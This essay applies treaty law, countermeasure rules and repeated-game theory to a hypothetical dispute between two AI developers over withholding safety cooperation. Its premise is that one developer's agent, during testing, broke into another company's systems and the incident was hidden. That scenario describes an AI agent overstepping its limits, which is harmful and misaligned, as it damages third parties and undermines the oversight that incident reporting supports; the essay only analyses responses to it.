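Treaties with more than two parties need more careful rules, since a suspension can also hurt states that have complied. The other parties can suspend or terminate the treaty if they all agree. A state that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty on its own, but only towards the state at fault. Any innocent party can suspend its performance towards all the others if the breach radically changes everyone's position, as it might under a disarmament treaty.

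Under paragraph 5, however, none of these rights applies to provisions "relating to the protection of the human person" in treaties of a humanitarian character, especially provisions that forbid reprisals against the people a treaty protects. If one army mistreats its prisoners, the other must still treat its own prisoners properly.

Switzerland proposed the exception at the conference that negotiated the convention, where delegates linked it to treaties on war victims, refugees, slavery and genocide. For its main rationale, Chatinakrob cites the international lawyers Bruno Simma and Christian Tams, who argue that it stops the beneficiaries of such treaties from losing their rights in a conflict between the parties. Suspending a prisoner of war's protection would punish him for conduct by his government that he did not choose and can rarely change.

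The same principle appears elsewhere in the law of war. The International Committee of the Red Cross accepts that reciprocity can affect whether a humanitarian treaty applies, but not whether a state must respect it. The ICTY, the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, rejected as "absolutely fallacious" the argument that one side's violations entitle the other to commit its own.

Gerald Fitzmaurice, who wrote early reports on treaty law for the UN's International Law Commission, offered a way to tell which obligations can depend on reciprocity. Chatinakrob summarises his three categories:

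| Obligation | What it involves | Closest match between AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal | The parties exchange benefits with one another | Early access to research |
| Integral | Each party is bound absolutely, as under the Genocide Convention | Urgent alerts about threats to the public |
| Interdependent | Each party is bound only if all the others take part | A joint pause in development |

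The matches in the last column are only approximate. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists a joint pause as one form of collaboration. A might reasonably agree to pause only if B does too, because pausing alone could give B the lead. An alert, however, protects the public just as well after B's breach as before it.

### How far the treaty rule reaches a private agreement

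The convention governs treaties between states, so A and B can use article 60 only as an analogy. The International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971* gives that analogy some support. South Africa had governed Namibia under a League of Nations mandate, which the UN General Assembly ended because of South Africa's breaches. The Court held that a right to terminate for breach must be presumed in all treaties, apart from the humanitarian provisions covered by paragraph 5, and added that this power is inherent in "any agreement".

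That remark is weak support for a rule about companies. The international lawyer Herbert Briggs objected that the Court gave no evidence that its general principle holds even among states. The remark also extends the right to end an agreement, while the Court limited the exception to humanitarian treaties.

The Court's practical advice helps A more. UN members had to stop making treaties with South Africa that covered Namibia, and stop applying existing bilateral treaties there if these involved active cooperation between governments. But the Court did not apply the same rule to humanitarian conventions, because abandoning them might hurt Namibians. More generally, it wanted Namibians to keep the benefits of international cooperation. For example, other states should still recognise the births, deaths and marriages that South African officials registered there.

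So the Court expected states to withhold a good deal from the wrongdoer, except where doing so would hurt people who had done no wrong. A is more like those states than like an army with prisoners, because an army that mistreats its prisoners harms people in its power, whereas A would be refusing to help people it does not control.

Even among states, the scope of the exception is uncertain. Chatinakrob describes disagreement over which treaties have a humanitarian character and how to treat agreements that also serve other interests. A safety agreement between AI companies would serve both kinds of interest. A warning that someone is using a model to develop a biological weapon could save lives, but a report about a prompt that makes a chatbot swear mostly saves the company embarrassment. Paragraph 5 also protects only particular provisions, so states may still suspend the rest of a treaty.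 By analogy, it would not support a rule that A must keep performing every duty it owes B.

Article 43 of the convention fits A's case better. Under it, a state that suspends a treaty must still fulfil any duty in the treaty that international law would impose anyway. Likewise, if A would have a duty to warn B's users without any agreement, it still has that duty after suspending one. Article 60 also leaves in place a treaty's own terms on breach. A and B could similarly list in their agreement the duties that continue after a breach, much as the law of countermeasures keeps certain obligations in force.

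### Comparing the harms

A concern for outsiders does not rule out all withholding, because they also gain if it gets B to disclose its incident and report later ones. Withholding benefits them on balance only if

rise in the chance that B complies × value of that compliance to outsiders

is greater than

daily harm of withholding × number of days it lasts.

Only the increase in B's chance of disclosing the incident counts. If that chance is 40 per cent anyway and withholding raises it to 50 per cent, the increase is 10 percentage points, or 0.1. The value of compliance includes what A could learn about its own agents and how the company that B's agent broke into could use the information.

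Nobody has measured these quantities for AI developers, so the numbers below are illustrative. In this example, B's compliance is worth 100 units and the suspension lasts 30 days.

| What A withholds | Rise in chance of compliance | Expected gain | Daily harm | Harm over 30 days | Break-even length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent alerts | 10 points | 10 | 2 | 60 | 5 days |
| A's own incident reports | 6 points | 6 | 0.4 | 12 | 15 days |
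| Cross-testing | 8 points | 8 | 0.2 | 6 | 40 days |
| Early research | 5 points | 5 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 100 days |

Withholding alerts for 30 days would do much more harm than good here, even though the table assumes that alerts put the most pressure on B. The suspension would have to raise the chance of compliance by more than 60 percentage points to be worthwhile. The five-day break-even length assumes an ordinary month, in which A may or may not learn of a threat. In this case A already has evidence of one, so the daily harm is much higher. At 10 units a day, the break-even length falls to one day, and the attack could come sooner.

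Withholding A's own incident reports would mirror B's breach exactly, but it is also unjustified on these numbers. One reason Felstead gives for sharing incidents is to prevent repeated mistakes. A could instead withhold only its longer analysis and send B the facts B needs to check its own agents for the same fault.

Suspending the cross-test passes for 30 days and fails after 40. Since the test is not due until spring, A can announce the suspension now and pressure B for months before outsiders lose anything. This changes if B plans to release a new model soon after the test, because faults that A would have found may then reach the public.

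Withholding research is easy to justify, because it needs to raise the chance of compliance by only 1.5 percentage points. But if the draft paper describes a dangerous flaw that B's public models share, that part is an alert, and A should send it. A can also publish the paper on the planned date, so that B loses only early access.

Even for research, the result depends on how much B's compliance is worth. Suppose the incident is old, B has fixed the fault and the company it broke into already knows. If compliance is then worth only 20 units, the expected gain from withholding research falls to 1 unit, which is less than the harm of 1.5. A should therefore work out what B's disclosure would achieve before withholding anything.

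### What A may lose

A may also harm itself if its silence makes a serious accident at B more likely. After such an accident, the public and regulators may not distinguish carefully between B's models and A's, so A could lose customers or face stricter rules. Askell and colleagues count this kind of shared downside as a reason to cooperate.

B has already stopped providing honest incident reports, so if A cancels the cross-test, it loses another source of evidence just when it needs to know whether B has fixed its agent. A could reduce this loss by postponing its help with B's tests while asking to keep testing B's models, but B may well refuse such a one-sided arrangement.

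Felstead argues that collaboration gives each company a stake in the others' commitment to safety, which makes reckless action less likely. If he is right, a long suspension could weaken B's reasons for caution. The argument is plausible, but he gives no example of a company that behaved more safely because it collaborated. It also has little force against a short delay to one research paper.

### Whether unconditional help invites exploitation

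If A keeps helping whatever B does, B can hide its next incident and still receive A's help, and other developers may learn to do the same. Outsiders then face unreported faults. B may also spend less on its own monitoring if it can always count on A's warnings. A strict rule against withholding could therefore leave outsiders less safe than a rule that allows some withholding.

This is a good reason for A not to make all its help unconditional. It is a weaker objection to protecting alerts alone, since A could still withhold everything else. The earlier prisoner's dilemma gives a rough idea of how much A can protect. Let u be the share of A's help, measured by its value to B, that A never withholds. After A withdraws the rest permanently, B gets 1 + 4u points a round by defecting, instead of 1. The lowest discount factor at which the threat deters B then rises from 0.5 to

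0.5/(1 − u).

If a quarter of A's help is unconditional, B has to value the next round at about 67 per cent of the present one for the threat to deter it. If half is unconditional, the figure is 100 per cent, and even a small chance that the arrangement will end makes the threat too weak. So A can keep sending alerts after a defection and still deter a patient partner, as long as the alerts are worth well under half of what B gets from A. That condition may be hard to meet with a small developer that has no security team and depends on A's warnings.

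### Commercial penalties as a substitute

A may be able to put pressure on B while continuing to cooperate on safety. It could claim damages, end a discount or decline a joint product. Better still, the two companies could agree in advance on a sum that either must pay if it conceals a serious incident. The cost would fall mainly on B's business, and A's alerts would still protect B's users.

The option of a commercial penalty also weakens the case for withholding, because withholding should be judged only by what it adds to the penalty. Suppose the penalty alone raises the chance of compliance by 4 percentage points, and the penalty combined with withheld research raises it by 5. With the values in the table, withholding then adds an expected gain of 1 unit but causes 1.5 units of harm, so A should use the penalty alone.

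The penalty has to be large because B may expect to keep an incident secret. If B saves $10 million by hiding an incident and has a 25 per cent chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $40 million for concealment to lose money on average. Courts in some countries may reduce a sum they consider grossly excessive. B might also dispute the claim for years, so a deposit with a third party would work better than a promise to pay.

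Commercial measures can hurt outsiders too. If B's products run on A's models, closing B's account may interrupt services that B's customers need and block cross-tests. A may also have no business with B to cut back. An agreed payment is therefore usually a better substitute than a commercial cut-off, although A can claim the payment only if B accepted that term before the breach.

### Safety data in the hands of a reckless partner

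Sharing safety data with B may not protect outsiders. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can prevent accidents, but it also makes the model easier to sell. Even research with no commercial use can save B money and staff time that it can use to build its next model faster.

Felstead notes that US antitrust agencies once listed faster time to market among the possible benefits of collaboration between competitors. Felstead also quotes a safety researcher who left OpenAI and warned that, even if one lab wants to be responsible, others "can still cut corners to catch up". If B is cutting corners, A's research might help it bring a dangerous model to market sooner.

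The comparison of harms can include this risk. The daily harm of withholding is the protection outsiders lose minus the danger they avoid. Suppose A's research gives outsiders 0.05 units of protection a day but creates 0.08 units of danger by speeding B up. Withholding it then has a daily harm of −0.03, so outsiders gain from the suspension even if B never complies. These numbers are also illustrative, and A would struggle to estimate the real ones.

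The risk is much smaller for alerts. Evidence that an attacker is about to exploit a flaw helps B close that flaw and does very little to help it build a stronger model. Information about dangerous capabilities is a harder case. If A explains how it got a model to carry out a complex cyberattack, B can use the explanation to test its own model or to make that model better at hacking. The Forum's agreement permits only uses tied to safety or security, but A could not easily tell whether B's researchers had used an idea for something else.

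However, this argument is about recklessness, and a reckless company may have kept all its promises to A. A generally careful company may also hide one incident out of embarrassment. B's concealment is some evidence that it is reckless, but A would want more, such as a pattern of rushed releases or ignored test results. If A stops sharing research because it thinks B is reckless, an overdue incident report from B should not be enough for A to resume sharing. A should tell B which safety practices have to improve first.

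## Withholding as a limited countermeasure

When one state breaks an obligation to another, the injured state often has no court that can order the first to comply. It may respond by breaking an obligation of its own until the other state complies, which international lawyers call a countermeasure. Because states can easily abuse this power, lawyers have worked out fairly detailed limits on it. Those limits suggest a middle course for A, between treating B's breach as a release from A's own obligations and continuing as before.

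Articles 49 to 53 of the International Law Commission's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* contain the most developed version of these rules. The Commission is a UN body of legal experts. Its Articles are about states, and even for states they are not a treaty. In *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* (2001), the UN General Assembly took note of the Articles and commended them to governments, but left open whether to adopt them. Some of the rules still bind states as customary law. In a 2002 decision quoted in a UN collection of rulings on the Articles, the World Trade Organization's appeal body treated the rule on proportionality as a recognised principle of custom.

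None of this binds an AI company or gives it a legal defence. If A withholds something that it owes B unconditionally, a court applying contract law is unlikely to accept the excuse that a state could have done the same. Unless A and B write the rules into their agreement, the Articles are only a model for how A should use whatever right to withhold it already has.

A developer does not always need to justify withholding cooperation as a countermeasure. International lawyers distinguish countermeasures from retorsion, which is unfriendly conduct that breaks no obligation, such as ending voluntary aid. A member of the Frontier Model Forum that stops sending vulnerability reports may be doing something similar, because the published terms include no duty to send them. A countermeasure breaks an obligation that stays in force throughout, whereas suspending a treaty under article 60 of the Vienna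 Convention sets the obligation itself aside.

Countermeasures also differ from reciprocity in their justification. On the reciprocity view, A may stop helping because B has stopped doing its part. A countermeasure must also aim to get B to comply, so A has no grounds for one if B has already put things right or can no longer do so.

### Inducing compliance for a limited time

Under article 49, an injured state may take countermeasures only against the state responsible for the breach, and only to induce it to comply. Compliance means ending the breach, if it is still going on, and repairing the damage. B's breach continues as long as it hides the incident, so A can press for disclosure. A can also press B to pay for any harm the delay has caused. A may not withhold cooperation to punish B or to set an example for other developers.

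This affects when A has to stop withholding. The Commission thought that a state that had ended its breach and offered compensation could hardly remain a proper target merely because it refused a symbolic remedy, such as an apology, and it took a similar view of guarantees that the breach will not happen again. Contract law is more generous to A, since a party with good reason to doubt its partner can often hold off on its own obligations until it gets adequate assurance. A and B could reconcile the two approaches by agreeing that an incident report is complete only once an outside auditor has checked it. The check would then be part of what B already owes rather than a demand A adds during a dispute.

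Article 49 also limits countermeasures to non-performance "for the time being", and they should, as far as possible, leave the state able to resume its obligations. The Commission accepted that some effects cannot be undone, and gave the example of a duty to give notice of an activity, since notice is worthless once the activity has taken place. A's duty to warn B about an attack is of this kind, because a warning is useless after the attack.

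Withholding research is only partly reversible. A can start sending drafts again at any time, but B will never recover the weeks of head start it lost on the withheld draft. A postponed cross-test is easier to restore if B does not release the untested model in the meantime. If several measures would be effective, A should choose one it can reverse, so it should keep its testing team ready and postpone the test rather than cancel it.

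The rule that a countermeasure must target the wrongdoer protects outsiders only if they have rights of their own in the matter. A countermeasure does not excuse a state for breaking an obligation to a third state, but the Commission accepted incidental harm to those without such rights. If a government suspends a trade agreement and a company goes bankrupt as a result, the company may have no complaint. B's users are probably in the same position, since the safety agreement is unlikely to give them enforceable rights. Article 49 alone would therefore not stop A from withholding the warning.

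### Obligations that A must keep

Article 50 lists obligations that a state must keep whatever the other side has done. A state taking countermeasures must still respect the ban on force, fundamental human rights, humanitarian rules against reprisals and other peremptory norms, which are rules that states cannot set aside even by treaty.

A company's duty to send a security alert is not on this list, so the analogy depends on the reason for the list, which is that some obligations protect people who have no part in the dispute. To explain the human rights exception, the Commission drew on a UN committee's 1997 comment on economic sanctions. The committee distinguished pressure on a country's governing elite from the suffering that sanctions impose on its most vulnerable people. Withholding the draft paper puts pressure on the executives at B who decided to hide the incident, whereas withholding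 the attack warning would endanger B's users to achieve the same end.

A state must also follow any dispute procedure that applies between the two states and respect the inviolability of diplomats, embassies, archives and documents. These obligations help to end the dispute. The Commission reasoned that if states could target each other's diplomats in this way, the diplomats would become hostages and the two governments would lose a means of talking to each other when they needed it.

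A and B need the same kind of protection for their security contacts, who should keep answering calls during a dispute. A should also attend any arbitration the agreement provides for, and should not use B's confidential test data as leverage.

States can extend the list of protected obligations by treaty. WTO members, for example, need the organisation's authorisation before they suspend trade concessions to another member that has not complied with a ruling. A and B could likewise name their protected obligations in advance. A sensible list would include urgent alerts, the information each company needs to check its own models for a fault the other has found, confidentiality, and contact between their security teams. The list should be short, because A can no longer withhold anything on it.

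### Proportionality in two disputes

Article 51 requires a countermeasure to be commensurate with the injury, taking into account how serious the breach was and which rights are at stake. According to the Commission's commentary, this means considering the importance of the interest that the broken rule protects, as well as comparing losses. The position of other states may also matter. A measure can fail this test even if it would bring the wrongdoer back into compliance.

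The arbitrators' award in a dispute between the United States and France over air services, published by the United Nations as *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978), shows how roughly judges may have to apply this rule. In 1978 the American airline Pan Am planned six flights a week in each direction between the US West Coast and Paris. Passengers would change to a smaller plane in London. France refused permission because the agreement provided for such changes only on French or American territory. When Pan Am flew anyway, French police surrounded one of its planes at Orly airport on 3 May and sent it back to London with its passengers still on board.

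The United States proposed binding arbitration the next day. Its aviation board then ordered French airlines to file their flight schedules. A second order, due to take effect on 12 July, would have stopped Air France's three weekly flights between Paris and Los Angeles for as long as France blocked Pan Am's service. The governments signed an arbitration agreement on 11 July, so the second order never took effect.

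The arbitrators held unanimously that the United States had the right to act as it did. They thought it was not enough to compare Pan Am's losses with those the French airlines would have suffered, because France's refusal also raised a question of principle. That question mattered to American aviation policy, since the United States had similar agreements with many other countries. The arbitrators therefore found that the American measures did not appear "clearly disproportionate". They admitted that their judgment was very approximate, since neither side had given them enough evidence for a better one. One of the three, Paul Reuter, accepted the legal analysis but thought that serious doubts about proportionality remained.

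In the second dispute, the International Court of Justice (1997) rejected the countermeasure as disproportionate. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to jointly build and run a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary suspended its share of the work in 1989 and later abandoned it. After long negotiations failed, Czechoslovakia built an alternative on its own territory, known as Variant C, and diverted the river in October 1992. The Court agreed that Hungary had broken the treaty and that Czechoslovakia had repeatedly asked it to resume work. But Variant C took between 80 and 90 per cent of the river's water for Czechoslovakia's use before returning it to the main channel. The Court found that this deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource, with continuing effects on the ecology of the Szigetköz, a wetland region beside the river.

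Hungary had agreed to divert the Danube, but only as part of a joint project with shared benefits. The Court held that Hungary had not forfeited its basic right to a fair share of the water by breaking the treaty. Similarly, B shared its test data and vulnerability reports only for a joint purpose, so B's breach does not free A to use them in its own products.

The two measures also differed in how easily the state could undo them. The United States could have let Air France resume its flights within days, whereas a diverted river may damage a wetland for years. The Court did not decide whether Variant C was reversible, because it had already found the measure disproportionate.

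The Court, however, found nothing unlawful in the construction work before October 1992, since Czechoslovakia could still have abandoned it. A can therefore prepare to withhold without wronging B, for instance by telling its researchers not to send the draft before a certain date. If the agreement requires only one round of cross-testing a year, moving the spring round to the autumn may not be a breach.

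B's breach was serious, because it was deliberate and left A unable to check its own agents for the same fault. Holding back one paper for a few weeks is a mild response to that. Postponing the cross-test is more severe but still defensible, because A has reason to doubt how safely B tests agents. Cutting off all cooperation would be disproportionate, because the harm to B's users could far exceed anything A suffered.

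The Commission thought that a countermeasure is more likely to be proportionate if it concerns the same obligation as the breach, or a closely related one. Taken literally, this is poor advice for A, because the closest match to B's breach would be for A to hide its own incidents, and the earlier comparison of harms weighed against that. A should use the idea as a rough guide to how much to withhold, and decide what to withhold by considering who would be harmed.

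### Demand, notice and the end of the measure

Before taking countermeasures, a state must call on the other to comply. Article 52 also requires it to announce its decision and offer negotiations. These messages may go out close together or at the same time. They are meant to let the other state answer the claim and reconsider before the measure takes effect. B might have a good answer, for example that the police have asked it to keep the incident secret for a week.

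Article 52 lets a state take urgent measures without advance notice when it needs them to preserve its rights. If a state announces that it plans to freeze assets, for example, the owner may move them abroad first. A will seldom need this exception when it withholds something, because the draft paper is on A's own computers and B can't get it. The exception would be useful if B had access to a shared research folder and could copy everything in it after reading A's notice. In that case, A could close the folder first and write to B the same day.

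If the breach has ended and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both sides, the state must suspend its countermeasures, unless the other side is obstructing the proceedings. Both conditions must be met, so if B agrees to arbitration but still hides the incident, A can continue to withhold the paper under this rule. The Air Service arbitrators instead thought that the right to start countermeasures disappears to the extent that a tribunal can itself order suitable interim measures. A and B could appoint an emergency arbitrator with power to order disclosure within days, which would give A much less need to withhold anything.

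This matters more for companies than for states. The Commission accepted countermeasures as a form of self-help in a system that does not guarantee an impartial settlement. A company can usually go to court, although a lawsuit about an AI incident may last far longer than the danger.

Under article 53, A must end the countermeasure and resume sharing its research as soon as B has met its obligations, even if A would prefer not to. If B sends a report that omits the cause of the incident, A may keep withholding, but should tell B what is missing. A may not make resumption depend on anything B did not already owe it, such as a lower price for B's services.

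### The New START treaty

A recent dispute over nuclear arms shows how these rules apply to safety information. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections and regular data exchanges helped each side check on the other. Russia refused an American inspection in August 2022, and on 28 February 2023 it notified the United States that it was suspending the treaty. The United States considered the suspension legally invalid and treated Russia's conduct as a continuing breach.

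The US Department of State, in *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), described four countermeasures. They closely matched what Russia had stopped doing:

| Type of information | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Full data on nuclear forces, due every March and September | Did not send its March 2023 update | Withheld its own update on 30 March 2023 |
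| Notifications, such as changes in a missile's status or location | Stopped on 28 February 2023 | Withheld them from 1 June 2023 |
| Inspections | Refused them from August 2022 | Revoked Russian inspectors' visas and aircraft clearances, as of 1 June 2023 |
| Telemetry (technical data from missile flights) | Refused to meet to agree which launches to cover | Declined to provide it, as of 1 June 2023 |

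The United States continued to observe the treaty's central limits. It also kept notifying Russia of ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement and of major strategic exercises under a 1989 one. A launch notice helps prevent a country from mistaking a test for an attack, so it is the closest thing in this case to A's urgent alerts.

Several other features fit the Articles well. The department withheld its data only after confirming that Russia would not send its own, and it took the remaining steps two months later. It notified Russia in advance and offered to reverse the measures if Russia returned to compliance. On 15 May it published total figures for American forces, a small part of the data it had withheld from Russia. This preserved some openness towards the rest of the world, much as A would by publishing its paper on the planned date.

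The telemetry measure fits less well. By the department's own account, the treaty required the two sides to exchange telemetry only for launches they had both agreed on, and they had reached no agreement. If that is right, the United States broke no obligation by withholding the data, and the measure it called a countermeasure was an act of retorsion.

The measures had not restored compliance by the end of 2024. According to the department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*, Russia still refused inspections, sent no data or notifications, and would not convene the commission meant to settle problems between the two sides. The United States was highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits that year, but thought it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number at times. The report ends in December 2024 and does not cover the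 13 months before the treaty expired in February 2026.

These countermeasures may have deprived Russia of very little, so they are not enough to show that limited countermeasures do not work. Russia had not told the United States of any plan to send inspectors since February 2020, so revoking their visas took away something it was not using. A country willing to stop sharing its data may also not mind losing the other side's data. B, however, hid its incident while continuing to benefit from A's research and alerts. A can therefore put some pressure on B by withholding research that B wants, but this would not work on a partner that had lost interest in the whole arrangement.

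### A response that A could defend

Applied to A, the rules lead to a response in two parts. A sends the attack warning to B's security team at once, with all the evidence that the team needs, and does not mention the dispute. Separately, A's management writes to B's management. The clause number and dates in this draft are invented:

> Clause 6 of our agreement requires each company to report its serious incidents to the other. We have evidence that an agent you were testing in January broke into another company's systems, and you have not told us about it. Please send us a full report by 16 March, including what we need to check our own agents for the same fault. If we do not have the report by then, we will hold back the research paper due to you on 17 March. If we still do not have it on 15 April, we will postpone the May cross-test. We will send the paper and confirm a new test date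 within one working day of receiving a full report. If we disagree about whether the report is complete, we will accept an independent auditor's view. Meanwhile, we will continue to send you urgent warnings, report our own incidents and protect your confidential information. We would like to meet you this week. If we have the facts wrong, please show us.

In the letter, A both demands compliance and announces the measures, which article 52 allows. This gives B time to act before A withholds anything. A withholds the paper first because that step is the least likely to harm outsiders, and withholds the cross-test only if B stays silent for another month. The New START measures also came in two stages.

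The offer of an auditor addresses a likely dispute over whether B has complied. Without an auditor, B could send two vague paragraphs and claim to have complied, or A could keep objecting to an adequate report. The last line of the letter also matters because a state that takes countermeasures on a mistaken view of the facts may itself be in breach, so A should want to discover any mistake before it acts.

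A needs to decide privately what it will do if the letter fails. Once A has published the paper, it can no longer use it to put pressure on B. Postponing the test then becomes the main measure, and the earlier illustrative figures suggest that a missed cross-test starts to do more harm than good after about 40 days. The Articles set no maximum length for a suspension, but one that A renews every month for two years is not temporary in practice. By that stage A should either resume its obligations or use whatever right it has to end the agreement, while still warning B of urgent dangers.

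If B had broken a smaller promise, for example by sending its incident report a week late, the breach would be over and the damage probably slight. A could complain and ask for an explanation but would have no reason to withhold anything.

### Whether the limits weaken deterrence

A developer that favours firmer reciprocity could object that these rules do too little to deter B from hiding an incident. B knows that A's response will be moderate, come with a warning and end when B complies. If A discovers the incident, B can send its report before the deadline and lose nothing.

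The prisoner's dilemma payoffs give an idea of how serious this is. When B defects against a cooperating partner, it gains 2 points and A loses 3. Suppose proportionality means that A's response may cost B as much as the breach cost A, or 3 points. If A discovers a fraction *q* of B's breaches, and B does not discount later losses, the response deters B only if

3*q* ≥ 2, so *q* ≥ 2/3.

A would have to catch at least two breaches in every three. If it caught only one in four, the response would have to make B lose 8 points, well over twice A's injury. Article 51 does not require exact equality, but a measure that large would be hard to call commensurate.

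*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Vereshchetin* (1997) raised a related objection in the Danube case. Vereshchetin thought that Czechoslovakia had been fully entitled to divert the river, and that the majority should have named another way for it to defend its rights. Ending the treaty would have given Hungary what it wanted, and going to court was slow, since more than four years passed between the application and the hearings. Vereshchetin also considered the diversion reversible. He cited independent experts who said that Czechoslovakia could in principle remove most of the structures, at a cost of at least 30 per cent of what it had spent building them.

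This is a reasonable complaint about the judgment, because a victim whose only effective response is unlawful may have no remedy for years. But it does not show that the diversion was proportionate. Hungary lost most of its share of the river, whether or not Czechoslovakia had another option.

A is also better placed than Czechoslovakia was. It can claim compensation for the breach whether or not it takes countermeasures, and it can decline new projects with B without breaking any obligation. If the companies agreed beforehand on a payment for concealed incidents, that payment can be large enough to deter secret breaches, and A can use withholding only to get the report. Without such a payment, the objection is serious, and a limited countermeasure will do more to end breaches that A has discovered than to prevent hidden ones.

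### Whether A will stretch the limits

Someone who worries about outsiders will object, conversely, that the rules leave too much to the judgment of the developer with a grievance, which has to interpret flexible terms such as "commensurate", "urgent" and "as far as possible". A may sincerely believe that B's silence was outrageous, that the matter is urgent and that every part of B's report is inadequate. In the Air Service case, even three experienced arbitrators with written arguments from both governments could judge proportionality only roughly.

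States have applied the term "countermeasure" loosely. In a 2007 case summarised by the United Nations, the food companies Archer Daniels Midland and Tate & Lyle challenged a Mexican tax, which Mexico defended as a countermeasure meant to make the United States comply with the North American trade agreement. The tribunal found the tax disproportionate because Mexico could have pursued that aim without impairing the protections it owed to foreign investors. An AI company could similarly claim that it was keeping valuable research from a competitor as a safety countermeasure, and outsiders might take a long time to discover that the claim was false.

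The Commission recognised that countermeasures are open to abuse and that inequality between states makes this worse. The same is true of companies. A large developer that suspends cross-testing with a small one may lose little, while the small one could lose its best outside check on its models. If the large developer defects, the small one may depend on it too much to withhold anything. Rules that appear to treat both partners equally can therefore mostly benefit the stronger one.

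Withholding also risks escalation, because B may regard A's measure as a breach and respond with a countermeasure of its own. The Air Service arbitrators warned of this and wrote that countermeasures should be "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party". A countermeasure is safer when the stakes are small, which is another reason to begin by withholding a research paper.

The procedural rules help somewhat, because they require A to state in a letter what B did wrong, what A will withhold and what would end the measure. If A later demands something else, B or an arbitrator can cite the letter. The list of protected obligations helps more, because it leaves A little to interpret. A may persuade itself that a four-month delay to a paper is proportionate, but whether it sent a warning is hard to dispute.

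## Whether withholding brings a partner back to cooperation

A's letter gives B a reason to send its report, but the deterrence calculations behind the letter don't account for mistakes. An engineer at B may forget to send an alert, or A's spam filter may delete one that B sent on time. Game theorists call such errors noise. Even a little noise can cause two companies that both want to cooperate to withhold from each other much of the time.

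### One mistake between two tit-for-tat players

Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat and have cooperated for months, until B defects by accident:

| Round | A | B | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Defects by mistake | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |

In round 2, A copies B's mistake while B copies A's earlier cooperation. From then on they take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

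A second mistake may restore cooperation, but it may also leave both of them defecting, with 1 point each, until someone errs again. In the long run they spend a quarter of the rounds in each of the four possible combinations of moves, so each player averages

(3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

They would score just as well by choosing each move with a coin toss. Making mistakes rarer only delays the decline. If each company errs in 1 per cent of its moves, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average. That might take a few months if each round is an alert, or 50 years if each is an annual cross-test. Permanent withdrawal does even worse when companies make mistakes, because the first mistake ends cooperation for good and each company then averages about 1 point a round.

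### Forgiveness and contrition

A player using generous tit-for-tat always answers cooperation with cooperation, but also forgives some defections. In *Tit for Tat in Heterogeneous Populations* (1992), Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund worked out how often a player can forgive before its partner gains from occasionally defecting. With the payoffs used here, a player can forgive one defection in three. If B defects once, it gains 2 points. A then retaliates with a probability of 2/3, and B loses 3 points if A does, so B's expected loss equals its gain.

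This assumes that B is perfectly patient. With a δ of 0.9, B loses only 2.7 points from retaliation in the next round, so A can safely forgive only about one defection in four.

When both companies forgive one defection in three, a mistake leads to an average of two retaliations before one company forgives. If they err in 1 per cent of their moves, each averages about 2.97 points, almost as much as they would without mistakes.

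No company would choose at random which breaches to forgive, but some unpredictability about which ones it will forgive is useful. If A announced that it would ignore any report less than a week late, B could send every report six days late, so A does better to judge small lapses case by case.

In contrite tit-for-tat, a player that defects without cause loses its good standing and regains it by cooperating while the other retaliates. It does not treat that retaliation as a new offence. If B defects by mistake in round 1, A defects in round 2 while B cooperates, and both cooperate from round 3. Each gets 5 points over the first two rounds, instead of the 6 they would have got if both had cooperated.

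However, contrition works only if both players know who made the mistake. If A's spam filter deletes B's alert, A retaliates for a defection that never happened. B sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates, and the two go back to alternating retaliation. Generosity still helps, because either player can end the retaliation without knowing who started it.

B hid its incident on purpose, so forgiving accidents does not require A to forgive the concealment. But before A withholds anything, it asks B by letter to correct the facts, and so gets some of the benefit of generosity while giving up very little. Contrition would require B to disclose the incident and, if the paper is already late, to accept the delay without suspending its own alerts in response.

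### Experiments on retaliation and punishment

People in laboratory experiments also do better when they are slow to retaliate. Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber tested this in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012). They had 384 people at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a 7/8 chance of another round after each one. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each player's move with a probability of 1/8. Players saw the move their partner ended up making but not the one the partner had intended.

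The researchers also varied how much a player's cooperation benefited the partner, from 1.5 to 4 times what it cost the player. Participants cooperated in roughly a third of their moves at the lowest ratio and in about half or more at the higher ones. Where cooperation could sustain itself, the successful strategies were lenient, meaning they did not retaliate for a first defection. Many were also forgiving and tried to return to cooperation after retaliating.

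This is the most relevant laboratory evidence because players could respond to a defection only by ceasing to cooperate, which is a form of withholding. It suggests that A should not suspend anything over the first missed alert. It applies less to a serious incident that B deliberately hid, because A can ask B for an explanation, which the players could not ask of their partners.

Other experimenters have let people pay to punish. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put 240 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 units of money a round. Every unit a student contributed to a common project paid 0.4 units to each of the four members, so the group received 1.6 units in total but the contributor lost 0.6. In some rounds, students could spend 1 unit to make another member lose 3. The groups changed every round, so a student who punished someone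 would never benefit from that person's better behaviour.

Many students punished anyway, and contributions rose. In the last round without punishment, about three-quarters of the students contributed 5 units or less, while more than three-quarters contributed at least 16 in the last round with it.

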